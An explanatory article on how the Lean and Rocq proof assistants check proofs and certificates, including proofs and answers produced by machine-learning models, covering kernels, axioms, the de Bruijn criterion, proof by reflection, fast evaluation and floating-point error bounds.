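# Using Lean and Rocq to verify what machine-learning systems produce

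## What do Lean and Rocq check?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language strict enough for the program to check every step. Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are two of the most widely used. Mathematicians use them when an argument is too long or delicate for ordinary refereeing, and engineers use them to prove that compilers, cryptographic code and other software behave as intended. Because the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, people have more recently begun using proof assistants to check the proofs and programs that machine-learning systems now write faster than anyone can read.

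The check establishes less than it may first appear to, and the easiest way to see why is to follow one small theorem through both systems.

### One theorem, from source text to verdict

The sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof takes a line: if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). A complete version in Lean looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

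theorem even_add (m n : Nat) :
    IsEven m → IsEven n → IsEven (m + n) := by
  intro ⟨a, ha⟩ ⟨b, hb⟩
  exists a + b
  omega
```

And in Rocq:

```coq
From Stdlib Require Import Lia.

Definition is_even (n : nat) : Prop := exists k, n = 2 * k.

Theorem even_add (m n : nat) :
  is_even m -> is_even n -> is_even (m + n).
Proof.
  intros [a ha] [b hb].
  exists (a + b).
  lia.
Qed.
```

The Rocq file first loads an arithmetic library. Otherwise, both files begin by defining n as even when there is some k with n = 2k. They then state the theorem formally and prove it using tactics, which are instructions that each build part of the proof. The first tactic takes apart the assumptions that m and n are even. This gives a number a with a fact, labelled `ha`, that m = 2a, and a number b with a fact, labelled `hb`, that n = 2b. The second tactic supplies a + b as the number whose double is m + n. This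 leaves the equation m + n = 2(a + b), which `omega` in Lean and `lia` in Rocq, both general procedures for linear arithmetic, prove automatically. In his conference slides *Lean*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), compares proving theorems this way to a computer game in which the goals and hypotheses are the board and the tactics are the moves.

Lean processes this text in stages before passing the result to the part of the system that decides whether the proof is correct. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, a parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates what the user wrote into fully explicit terms of a much smaller core language. It has to work out from context what the source leaves out, such as that k is a natural number and which of the many operations written `*` the user meant. The elaborator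 also runs the tactics.

The product is a proof term, the complete formal object that represents the proof. In simplified form, the one for `even_add` is:

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b) p))
```

Here `p` stands for the term that `omega` built for the equation. This term is typically longer than the rest of the proof term. Rocq builds a proof term of the same shape. The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, checks the whole proof term against the statement without considering the tactics that produced it.

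### Statements as types

The kernel checks the term's type, much as a compiler checks types in a program. In many programming languages every expression has a type: 3 is a number, "three" is a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that multiplies one by the other. Coq gives everything in its language a type, including proofs and types themselves, as described in *Typing rules*, a chapter of the older Coq manual. Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a term of that type. Logicians call this correspondence "propositions as types", or the Curry–Howard isomorphism.

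A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and the type A → B contains these functions. If f has type A → B and a has type A, then f(a) has type B. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* gives this as the primitive operation of application. In logic, this is the step from "A implies B" and "A" to "B". A proof of "for all n, P(n)" is a function that returns a proof of P(n) for each n. The type of its result depends on its argument, which is why the approach is called dependent type theory. A proof of "there exists a k with P(k)" is a pair consisting of a particular k and a proof of P(k).

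The term for `even_add` is therefore a function of four arguments, two numbers and two proofs, and the kernel works out its type from the inside out. The innermost part, `p`, has type m + n = 2(a + b). Pairing `p` with a + b gives a term of type "there is a k with m + n = 2k", which is what `IsEven (m + n)` unfolds to. Including the four arguments gives the type of the whole function. The kernel accepts the proof because this type matches the statement of the theorem, so checking the proof consists entirely of type checking.

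A wrong proof fails at the same comparison. One of de Moura's slides shows an attempt to prove that 3 is odd using 2 as the witness. This requires a term of type 3 = 2 · 2 + 1, and no such term exists, so Lean rejects the attempt. In everyday use, a tactic usually reports the error before anything reaches the kernel. The kernel's check matters in the rarer case where a buggy tactic reports success but produces a bad term.

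Comparing types is more than matching symbols, because the kernel also computes. Both systems introduce the natural numbers as an inductive type, a type given by a list of constructors that generate all its members. The natural numbers have two constructors, 0 and the successor S, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(S(0)), and nothing is a natural number that these two cannot build. Addition is a recursive function on this type. In Rocq it has the clauses 0 + m = m and S(n) + m = S(n + m), and so 2 + 2 reduces in three steps:

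S(S(0)) + 2 → S(S(0) + 2) → S(S(0 + 2)) → S(S(2))

In Lean and Rocq, equality is an inductive type with a single constructor, reflexivity, which proves x = x. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, it is enough to write `rfl` in Lean or `eq_refl` in Rocq. The kernel reduces both sides to the same term, 4, and accepts reflexivity as the proof. Terms that agree in this way are called "definitionally equal".

Computation alone does not prove every true equation. With Rocq's clauses, 0 + n reduces to n even when n is unknown, but n + 0 does not, since neither clause applies until the first argument is known to be 0 or a successor. The equation n + 0 = n therefore needs a proof by induction. Lean's addition recurses on its second argument, so in Lean 0 + n = n needs the induction instead. *What is the kernel?*, by ammkrn, lists definitional equality among the core operations of Lean's kernel, alongside type inference,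 reduction and the checking of inductive types. The list also includes an optional extension for number literals. Without it, arithmetic on large numbers would mean counting successors.

### Axioms

An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. *Axioms*, another chapter of the Lean manual, defines it as a postulated constant, meaning that the user declares that a type has a member without constructing one. The type can be a false statement. For example, the chapter declares an axiom of type `False` and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. The kernel correctly accepts the derivation, because 2 = 5 follows from the axiom.

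An axiom can seem reasonable and still introduce a contradiction. The same chapter gives the example of parametricity, a principle from programming-language theory. In some languages, a function that works on lists of every type cannot inspect the elements, so transforming them before applying the function gives the same result as transforming them afterwards. Anyone who adds this principle to Lean as an axiom can prove a contradiction, because Lean's standard axioms allow a function that empties lists of natural numbers and leaves all other lists unchanged.

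Lean cannot test new axioms for consistency, but the command `#print axioms even_add` lists every axiom that the theorem `even_add` depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean also treats `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so the list shows when a theorem relies on an unfinished lemma, even one deep in a library. In Rocq, `Print Assumptions` produces the list and `Admitted` stands in for a missing proof.

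### De Bruijn's principle

This machinery allows the producer of a proof to be unreliable as long as the checker is reliable. The Lean manual's overview applies this principle to tactics, whose bugs do not threaten soundness because the kernel checks each term they produce. The Rocq Prover manual applies it to plugins from outside the project. The same principle covers language models. A model that gets ninety-nine proofs wrong and one right is still useful, because the kernel will reject the wrong proofs and accept the right one.

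People already rely heavily on these checks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He supplied about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, too soon for anyone to have read the code, the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof after running the code through the checker.

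The idea of a small checker separate from the prover goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, date the conception of his system, Automath, to 1968. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn insisted that proving and checking were different jobs. He compared an automatic prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who must absorb whatever is taught. He also described formal mathematics as an assembly line on which a genius starts the work, less and less gifted people fill ever smaller gaps, and the checker at the end needs endurance but no insight. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting tested the scheme by translating an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into Automath. The computers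 were always fast enough for this, but their limited memory was a problem.

The name "de Bruijn criterion" came later. Simpson (1998), in *Barendregt's ideas on "computational f.o.m."*, reports Henk Barendregt using it for the demand that a simple program be able to decide whether a proof is correct. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, makes independence part of the definition. He separates the proof document, which is the tactic script, from the proof object, which is the term, and points out that somebody who absolutely distrusts the proof can write a checker for the term. Rocq's manual uses the name for a weaker requirement, that a single system have a small and well-delimited trusted core. A small kernel guards against bugs in tactics, but guarding against a soundness bug, an error in the kernel that lets a false statement through, requires a second checker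 written by someone else. De Bruijn seems to have favored the second checker. On whether a checker could confirm its own correctness, he wrote that a narrator's assurances should not dissolve anyone's doubts, and that it was better "to get support from a different person".

Both Lean and Rocq now have alternative checkers. Lean's original checker, its kernel, is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete second checker, written in Lean, that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Another checker is written in Rust. For Rocq, the MetaRocq project provides alternative checkers that its developers have proved correct in Rocq itself.

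### Two systems and their differences

Rocq is almost thirty years older than Lean. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began it at the French institute INRIA in 1984 as an implementation of the Calculus of Constructions, a logic in the tradition of Automath, and Christine Paulin extended it with inductive types in 1991. According to the history in the Rocq Prover manual, by 1988 the developers had separated out a trusted engine that re-checked every finished proof term, so they did not have to certify the tactics. The old name, Coq, alluded to the calculus (CoC), to Coquand and to the French rooster. The new name honours Rocquencourt, where the work started, according to the Rocq Prover website. The release of version 9.0 on 12 March 2025 completed the change, according to the release notes (Rocq Prover, 2025). De Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean manual,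 the original goal was to combine a small kernel that others could implement independently with the convenience of automatic solvers. Lean 4, the current version, was officially released in September 2023, two months after de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the non-profit Lean FRO to develop it.

Lean and Rocq have similar logics, and the choice between them hardly matters for `even_add`, but for larger work it does, starting with their axioms. Mathematics in Lean is usually classical and freely uses three standard axioms. `propext` makes equivalent statements equal. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when a user forms a quotient, as in arithmetic modulo n. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any non-empty type, and together with the other two it implies that every statement is either true or false. Rocq starts without that law. In its constructive logic, anyone who proves that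 something exists has to supply an example. Barendregt and Wiedijk illustrate the difference with an unsolved problem Q. Classically, there exists a number that is 0 if Q is true and 1 if Q is false, but nobody can say which number it is. Many Rocq users add classical axioms to allow such arguments. An auditor of a Lean proof therefore looks for axioms beyond the standard three, while a Rocq proof may use no axioms or any that the library's developers chose to assume.

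Lean and Rocq also treat two proofs of the same statement differently. Suppose a program represents each even number as a pair containing the number and a proof that it is even, and two such pairs contain the number 4 with different proofs. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as definitionally equal, so the pairs are equal without further proof. Rocq's ordinary universe of statements, `Prop`, lacks this rule, so the user must prove that the two proofs are equal, assume that as an axiom, or move the statement to `SProp`, a separate universe where the rule holds. Lean's rule has theoretical drawbacks. According to the Lean manual, definitional equality is not always transitive, and a contrived input can make the type checker run forever. The manual states that neither problem affects soundness and that there is no known case of the type checker running forever except on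 code written to make it do so.

Any system of this kind must restrict recursion, because a function that calls itself forever can prove anything. If f(n) is defined as f(n), type checking alone would accept f as a function from numbers to proofs of `False`, and f(0) would then be such a proof. Rocq's kernel accepts recursive definitions directly, but applies a syntactic guard condition, which tests that the recursive calls go to smaller pieces of the argument. Lean's kernel has no such test. Instead, Lean's elaborator must first rewrite every recursive function in terms of recursors, basic operators that come with each inductive type and always terminate. This keeps the test, which is easy to get wrong, out of the trusted code. But when the recursion does not follow the structure of the data, the rewritten function is often slow inside the kernel, and its defining equations may need proofs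 instead of holding by computation.

Rocq's module system lets users package definitions and theorems behind an interface and write developments that work for any package with that interface. Modules are part of the core language, so the kernel has to handle them. In a thread on Rocq's forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a contributor says that modules have accounted for a large share of the bugs, and that `Print Assumptions` can be unreliable when modules are involved, so it is safer to run the separate checker `coqchk`. In Lean, a module is just a source file, and the kernel works with a plain map from names to declarations.

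Finally, people often want to run what they have verified. Rocq can extract a program by removing the proofs and translating the rest into OCaml, Haskell or Scheme. CompCert, a verified C compiler, is the best-known program produced this way. Lean is itself a programming language, with a compiler that emits C. The compiler works on a function with its recursion intact, while the kernel checks the version with recursors, so the code that runs and the term that the kernel checked are different translations of the same source. Both systems also support fast computation inside proofs. Rocq has two fast evaluators in its trusted kernel, which the Rocq Prover website describes as compiling terms to bytecode or to native code. Lean can use compiled code in a proof, but it then records the result as an axiom, and since version 4.29 it has recorded a separate axiom for each computation.

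### What acceptance means

According to the Lean manual's page on validating proofs, Lean's acceptance of `even_add` means that the statement elaborated successfully and the kernel accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The same goes for Rocq. In both systems, an accepted statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, if the trusted base works.

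The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to establish the stated theorem. It includes the kernel, the consistency of the logic, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the hardware. De Bruijn went through much the same list and did not see how anyone could reach an absolute guarantee, though he thought computers were better in every respect than people doing the same mechanical work. The elaborator is outside the trusted base as far as the proof is concerned, because the kernel re-checks the term. But the elaborator also translates the statement, and if it interprets some notation in an unexpected way, the kernel could accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

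The definitions are also part of the claim. If `IsEven` were mistakenly defined as `∃ k, n = k`, every number would count as even. The same three tactics would still work, and both kernels would correctly accept the proof, since the theorem follows from that definition. This would be a misformalisation, a formal statement whose meaning differs from the intended one. The kernel has no access to the intended meaning, and the name `IsEven` does not affect the check.

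## How can the result of a computation be turned into a theorem?

Programs, including machine-learning systems, usually return an answer without a proof. The answer might be a factorisation, a yes or no, or a bound on some quantity. A kernel accepts only proof terms, so the answer becomes a theorem only when someone supplies a proof that it is correct.

The result of a computation can be turned into a theorem in three ways. The program can return a certificate, which is extra data that makes the answer easy to check. The proof assistant can run the computation itself while it checks the proof. Or somebody can prove once that the program is correct on every input.

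### Certifying that a number is prime

Suppose a model claims that 2³² + 1 = 641 × 6,700,417. It may have remembered this from a textbook, since Leonhard Euler found the factorisation in 1732, or it may have guessed. One line of Lean settles the matter:

```lean
example : 2^32 + 1 = 641 * 6700417 := by decide
```

The kernel checks the equation 2³² + 1 = 641 × 6,700,417 by computing both sides. It gets 4,294,967,297 each time and accepts. The factors themselves serve as the certificate, and they were much harder to find than to check. Pierre de Fermat had believed that the number was prime.

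Showing that 641 is prime takes more than one multiplication, because primality is a claim about every possible divisor. For 641 it would be enough to try the numbers up to 25, but for a number with a hundred digits no computer could finish the search. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt described a certificate that works for large primes too. For 641 it consists of the number 3 and the factorisation 640 = 2⁷ × 5. The checker computes three powers of 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 641:

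- 3⁶⁴⁰ = 1
- 3³²⁰ = −1 (that is, 640)
- 3¹²⁸ = 357

Repeated squaring computes these powers in few steps. Starting from 3, seven squarings modulo 641 give 9, 81, 151, 366, 628, 169 and 357, so 3¹²⁸ is congruent to 357.

The theorem that links these facts to primality goes back to Édouard Lucas and is in Mathlib as `lucas_primality`. It states that a number n > 1 is prime if some a satisfies aⁿ⁻¹ = 1 modulo n and a⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ𐞥 ≠ 1 modulo n for every prime q that divides n − 1. For n = 641 the only such primes are 2 and 5, so the checker needs the exponents 320 and 128.

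The proof uses the smallest positive exponent d for which 3ᵈ = 1 modulo 641. Since 3⁶⁴⁰ = 1, d must divide 640. If d were less than 640, it would divide 640/2 = 320 or 640/5 = 128, and then 3³²⁰ or 3¹²⁸ would be 1. Neither equals 1, so d = 640. The first 640 powers of 3 therefore leave 640 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 640. Each of them has an inverse modulo 641, because multiplying it by a further power of 3 gives 1. A divisor of 641 other than 1 and 641 could not have an inverse, so no such divisor exists and 641 is prime.

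The certificate also relies on 2 and 5 being prime. With larger numbers, the prime factors of n − 1 may need certificates of their own. For example, the certificate for 6,700,417 uses the factorization 6,700,416 = 2⁷ × 3 × 17,449. Then 17,449 needs a certificate, which uses 17,448 = 2³ × 3 × 727, and 727 needs one, which uses 726 = 2 × 3 × 11². Pratt showed that the whole chain stays short. Producing it can still be very hard because it requires factoring n − 1, but whoever makes the claim has to do that, not the checker.

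A checker for primality certificates is a short program that takes a number n and a certificate c and returns true or false. To turn its result into a theorem, we prove once, for all n and c, that n is prime whenever the checker returns true. A result of false does not prove that n is composite. If the model had produced a certificate for 641 with base 2 instead of 3, the checker would have returned false even though 641 is prime. Since 641 divides 2³² + 1, we have 2³² = −1 and 2⁶⁴ = 1 modulo 641, so 2³²⁰ = 1 and the test fails.

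Checkers without a correctness proof can be unreliable. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems for AI systems, has a custom verifier program for each problem. Adamczewski (2026) notes in *OEIS OPEN* that two of these problems were removed in July 2026 because their verifiers would not have detected correct solutions reliably enough.

### Certificates for formulas, polynomials and counterexamples

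Many questions about circuits, schedules and programs reduce to whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. If there is one, the assignment is the certificate. If there is none, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the certificate has to rule out every assignment. Take four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Clauses 1 and 2 imply that a is true, because one of them requires it whichever value b has. Clauses 3 and 4 likewise imply that a is false. This is a contradiction, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. A SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments, can record its reasoning as a list of such steps ending in a contradiction. The checker only needs to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

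These lists of steps can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about colouring Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. Checking a proof of that size is itself a large computation, though each step is simple.

To certify that a polynomial is never negative, one can write it as a sum of squares. For example, it is not obvious that x² − 2xy + 2y² − 2y + 1 is non-negative for all real x and y, but it equals (x − y)² + (y − 1)². With Mathlib, the certificate becomes a proof in three steps:

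```lean
example (x y : ℝ) :
    0 ≤ x^2 - 2*x*y + 2*y^2 - 2*y + 1 := by
  have h : x^2 - 2*x*y + 2*y^2 - 2*y + 1
      = (x - y)^2 + (y - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  positivity
```

The tactic `ring` proves that the polynomial equals the sum of squares, `rw` replaces the polynomial with that sum, and `positivity` proves that the sum is non-negative because squares are. Programs that search for sums of squares usually work numerically and return coefficients such as 0.99999998. Somebody has to round these to exact numbers before `ring` can confirm the identity.

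Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares of polynomials. The standard example is Theodore Motzkin's M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. It still has a certificate, but one has to multiply by a square first:

(x² + y²)² M = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so M is non-negative away from the origin, and at the origin M is 1. Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every non-negative polynomial has a certificate of this general kind, but the multiplier and the squares can be far larger than the polynomial.

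In July 2026, an AI system produced a certificate that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions. The conjecture had been open since 1939, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026). It concerns maps that take n complex numbers to n complex numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point, and the conjecture was that if this determinant is a non-zero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge published a map in three variables, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). A map with an inverse cannot send two points to the same place, so this map has no inverse.

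Anyone can check this with school algebra. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, says that the verification is extremely quick but that a brute-force search would be unlikely to find the map. According to the post, 1,299 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

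A formal proof needs more than the arithmetic. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, another proof assistant. They had to prove that the entries in their matrix are the partial derivatives of the map, and that a map that sends distinct points to the same image has no polynomial inverse. They report that Lean versions appeared on the day the counterexample was announced.

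### Claims without short certificates

The counterexample leaves the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture open. A single map would be enough to refute that conjecture too, but if it is true, showing so would require a general proof. Adamczewski says the same of the vast majority of open problems in research mathematics, which require a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check.

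Finite problems can also lack short certificates. A route through a hundred cities proves that a route of that length exists, but not that no shorter one does. Every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate, since one could list every assignment, but if all of them had short certificates, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that certificates using only the clause-combining rule from the example above must be exponentially long for some simple families of formulas. These formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole, which is easy to refute by counting.

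A formal proof is the most general kind of certificate, but it too can be long. When a long proof would mostly record routine calculation, it is often better to have the proof assistant repeat the calculation.

### Running the computation inside the proof

Both kernels compute when they compare types, which is why reflexivity was enough to prove 2 + 2 = 4. *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines* (Melquiond, 2026) describes proof by reflection, which uses this computation on a large scale.

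Take the checker for primality certificates and call it `check`. Leaving out its definition and its correctness proof, a reflective proof in Rocq looks like this:

```coq
Theorem check_correct :
  forall n c, check n c = true -> prime n.

Theorem prime_641 : prime 641.
Proof.
  exact (check_correct 641 cert (eq_refl true)).
Qed.
```

`check_correct` turns a proof of `check 641 cert = true` into a proof that 641 is prime. The proof given to it is `eq_refl true`, whose type is `true = true`. To check that this type matches `check 641 cert = true`, the kernel has to evaluate `check 641 cert`. It accepts the proof if the result is `true` and rejects it if the result is `false`.

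A reflective proof stays short however long the computation takes. Showing that 6,700,417 is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root would take 2,587 divisions. An ordinary proof would need a step for each division, but a reflective proof leaves them out, so everyone who re-checks it has to repeat the computation.

Reflection also works well with certificates. The tactic `lia`, which finished the Rocq proof of `even_add`, searches for a certificate with unverified code and then has the kernel run a verified checker on it. *MirrorShard* (2013), which describes a reflective proof tool for Coq, calls fast evaluation essential to reflective proofs. But Coq's fastest evaluator at the time would also reduce parts of a statement that the tool's developers wanted to leave alone, so they replaced those parts with variables before the computation and put them back afterwards.

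The four-colour theorem is the best-known large example. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than any referee could. Many mathematicians were uneasy about relying on a program that nobody had proved correct.

The proof of the four colour theorem starts by assuming that there is a smallest counterexample, a map that needs five colours although every smaller map needs at most four. It uses a finite list of configurations, which are small arrangements of regions. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler version in 1997 that has 633 configurations. One part of the proof shows that a smallest counterexample must contain a configuration from the list, and the other shows that it cannot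 contain any of them.

The second part involves a great deal of computation. Removing a configuration leaves a smaller map, which therefore has a four-colouring. If the colours around the gap allow the missing regions to be filled in, the whole map has a four-colouring after all. Otherwise, one can swap two colours along a connected chain of regions and try again. The swap keeps the colouring valid but may change the colours around the gap. A program checks that, for every possible colouring of the surrounding ring, such swaps eventually lead to one that lets the gap be filled in. For some configurations, one has to substitute a smaller arrangement instead of leaving a gap.

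Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four color theorem in Coq in 2005. He wrote the case checks as functions in Coq's own language, proved that a result of `true` implies what the argument needs, and had the kernel run them. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a contributor quotes Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison, who attribute the kernel's ability to do this to Coq's constructive logic, which allows the trusted core to compute. Gonthier also proved that the result about finite combinatorial maps carries over to maps in the real plane. The program that had worried people in 1976 now had a verified counterpart, and trusting the result now meant trusting Coq's kernel.

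### Faster evaluation and what it costs

By default, a kernel tries to avoid unnecessary work when it evaluates terms. Melquiond gives the example of comparing the factorial of 15 with 15 times the factorial of 14. In Rocq's basic natural numbers, writing out either value would take over a trillion successors. The kernel instead unfolds one definition, finds that the two sides have the same shape, and stops.

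The time Rocq takes to check by computation that two terms are equal can depend on which definition it unfolds first. The Rocq Prover manual gives the example of comparing `id (fact n)` with `fact n`, where `id` returns its argument. If the user has told Rocq to unfold `id` last, the comparison takes about 0.1 seconds for n = 8 and 0.5 seconds for n = 9, and the time grows with the factorial of n. If Rocq unfolds `id` first, the comparison takes a millisecond even for n = 100.

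Lean and Rocq both offer faster methods for computations that can't be avoided. The speeds in the table come from their manuals, and the gain depends on the program.

| Method | How it evaluates | Speed | What joins the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean `decide` | Elaborator, then kernel | Slowest in Lean, as it evaluates twice | Nothing beyond the kernel |
| Lean `decide +kernel` | Kernel only | Saves one of the two evaluations | Nothing beyond the kernel |
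| Lean `native_decide` | Compiled code | Can be much faster than either | Lean's compiler and any substituted code |
| Rocq `vm_compute` | Bytecode on a virtual machine | Dramatically faster than the ordinary full-evaluation tactic `cbv` | The virtual machine, part of Rocq's kernel |
| Rocq `native_compute` | Machine code, via OCaml | Typically two to five times faster than `vm_compute`, after a slower start | The translation to OCaml and OCaml's native compiler |

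The Rocq manual recommends `native_compute` only when `vm_compute` takes at least five to ten seconds and both the input and the output are small. Otherwise, compilation can take more time than it saves. Both methods ignore the user's hints about unfolding and compute everything, so they would be a poor choice for the factorial example.

*Type classes for efficient exact real arithmetic in Coq* (2011) notes that researchers had proved the abstract design of Rocq's virtual machine and its compilation scheme correct in Coq, but not the actual implementation. Much of the speed comes from using the processor's own integers instead of building integers from successors or other inductive structures, and the same paper mentions a large gain for primality tests. The Rocq Prover manual explains that these 63-bit integers enter the logic through axioms about their operations, and that `Print Assumptions`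 lists those axioms. According to the contributor in the forum thread, most of the bugs associated with the fast evaluators were in these primitive types.

Lean's `native_decide` relies more on code outside the kernel. It compiles a Boolean expression, runs it and, if the result is true, adds an axiom stating that the expression equals true. This is sound as long as the compiled code and the kernel's definitions always agree. According to the Lean manual, they may not, because the `implemented_by` attribute lets a programmer make compiled code use a different function from the one in the definition. Usually the substitute is a faster version of the same function. But if somebody replaces a function that returns false with one that returns true, `native_decide` proves that the original function returns true, the kernel can prove that it returns false, and any statement follows from the contradiction.

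Mathlib does not allow `native_decide` (Moreira-Rosa, *About native_decide*, 2025). Neither does Adamczewski's benchmark, which asks models to prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean. An independent checker cannot repeat a `native_decide` computation because it has no access to Lean's compiler.

The risk is smaller when a well-tested tactic invokes native evaluation. Lean's `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-width machine arithmetic, sends a logical formula to a SAT solver and uses compiled code to check the certificate the solver returns. In the discussion of Lean's native-evaluation axioms that began with *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), Kim Morrison points out that users of `bv_decide` need not trust the solver, only the code that checks its certificates. Each native computation now has its own axiom, so a sceptical reader can trace the axiom to the tactic that added it and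 test that computation by other means.

### Proving the program correct

Sometimes neither certificates nor reflection is practical, and it is better to prove the program itself correct. For factorisation, this would mean writing a function `factor` and proving that, for every n > 1, the numbers in `factor n` are all prime and their product is n. No answer would then need a separate check. The certificate checker has also been proved correct for all inputs, but it is much simpler than a fast factoring program, which is the main reason to use certificates.

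A verified program always returns a correct answer if it finishes, whereas an untrusted one may return something that the checker rejects. Verifying the program also works for problems that lack short certificates, but changing the algorithm usually means revising the proof. Nobody can prove that a language model's answers to mathematical questions are correct on all inputs, so for models this approach applies only to the programs they write, which a later section discusses.

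The program can run inside the kernel, or Rocq can extract it to OCaml code that runs outside. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) compares the two approaches for Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates verified arithmetic code for cryptography. The extracted code generator ran about ten times faster than the same program in the kernel. But the kernel has not accepted the extracted program's output as a theorem. The theorem is about the original function, so anyone who relies on the output also has to trust the extraction, the OCaml compiler and the machine that ran the program.

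### From floating-point numbers to real numbers

All the examples so far involve exact calculation, but most scientific computing and almost all machine learning use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 10¹⁶ then gives 0 instead of 1. A proof assistant can prove that the floating-point result is 0, but it would be a mistake to read this theorem about floating-point arithmetic as a statement about real numbers.

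One remedy is to prove an error bound. Each basic operation in this format has a relative error of at most 2⁻⁵³, except where numbers become too large or too small for the format. By adding up the effects of these errors over a calculation, one can prove that the true value lies within some distance e of the computed value. If e is 0.01, the true value must be positive when the program returns 0.3, but its sign is unknown when the program returns 0.003. Flocq, a Rocq library, supports such proofs by specifying each floating-point operation as an exact real operation followed by rounding.

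Interval arithmetic keeps track of the error automatically. It replaces each number with an interval that contains it, and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. Suppose a model outputs the claim that √2 + √3 is greater than π. To two decimal places, √2 lies in [1.41, 1.42] and √3 in [1.73, 1.74], so the sum lies in [3.14, 3.16]. This overlaps with the interval for π, [3.14, 3.15], so these bounds don't settle the claim. With one more digit, √2 lies in [1.414, 1.415] and √3 in [1.732, 1.733], so the sum is at least 3.146. Since π is less than 3.142, the claim is true. Squaring the endpoints confirms the bounds on the square roots. For instance, 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is greater than 2.

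Rocq's Interval library automates this kind of proof, including for definite integrals, and similar methods can bound the outputs of neural networks. The intervals can be much wider than necessary. If x lies in [0, 1], simple interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Splitting the range into smaller pieces or using a better formula often gives narrower intervals but requires more computation.

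The computation can use the processor's floating-point unit. According to the Rocq manual, the fast evaluators then rely on the processor following IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, so the hardware's arithmetic becomes part of the trusted base. Using exact rational numbers as interval endpoints avoids this dependence but is slower.

More precision can show that two numbers differ, but it can never prove that they are equal. For example, √(3 + 2√2) and 1 + √2 agree to any number of digits, and their intervals will overlap however small they become. Algebra proves them equal because (1 + √2)² = 3 + 2√2 and both numbers are positive. The same limit affects benchmarks that accept a model's formula when it matches a known value to many digits. HorizonMath, one such benchmark, describes the formulas it accepts as "best regarded as conjectures until proven", according to Adamczewski.

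## How is a proof written by an untrusted model checked?

When an answer has no short certificate, a language model can try to write a full formal proof in Lean or Rocq. It rarely succeeds on the first attempt, so developers run it in a loop. The proof assistant tries to build a proof term from what the model wrote, and the model uses any error messages to revise the proof.

Suppose a model is proving `even_add`, which states that m + n is even when m = 2a and n = 2b. The model must give a number whose double is m + n, and it gives a instead of a + b. `omega` then has to prove that m + n = 2a, which is false unless b = 0, so it fails and prints the conditions that a counterexample would have to satisfy. The model uses this output to identify the missing b and tries again. It can make thousands of such attempts without anyone reading them.

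For a long proof, the model often writes an outline first. It states the lemmas the proof is likely to need, puts `sorry` in place of their proofs, and checks that the main theorem follows from them. It then works on the lemmas one at a time or assigns them to other copies of itself.

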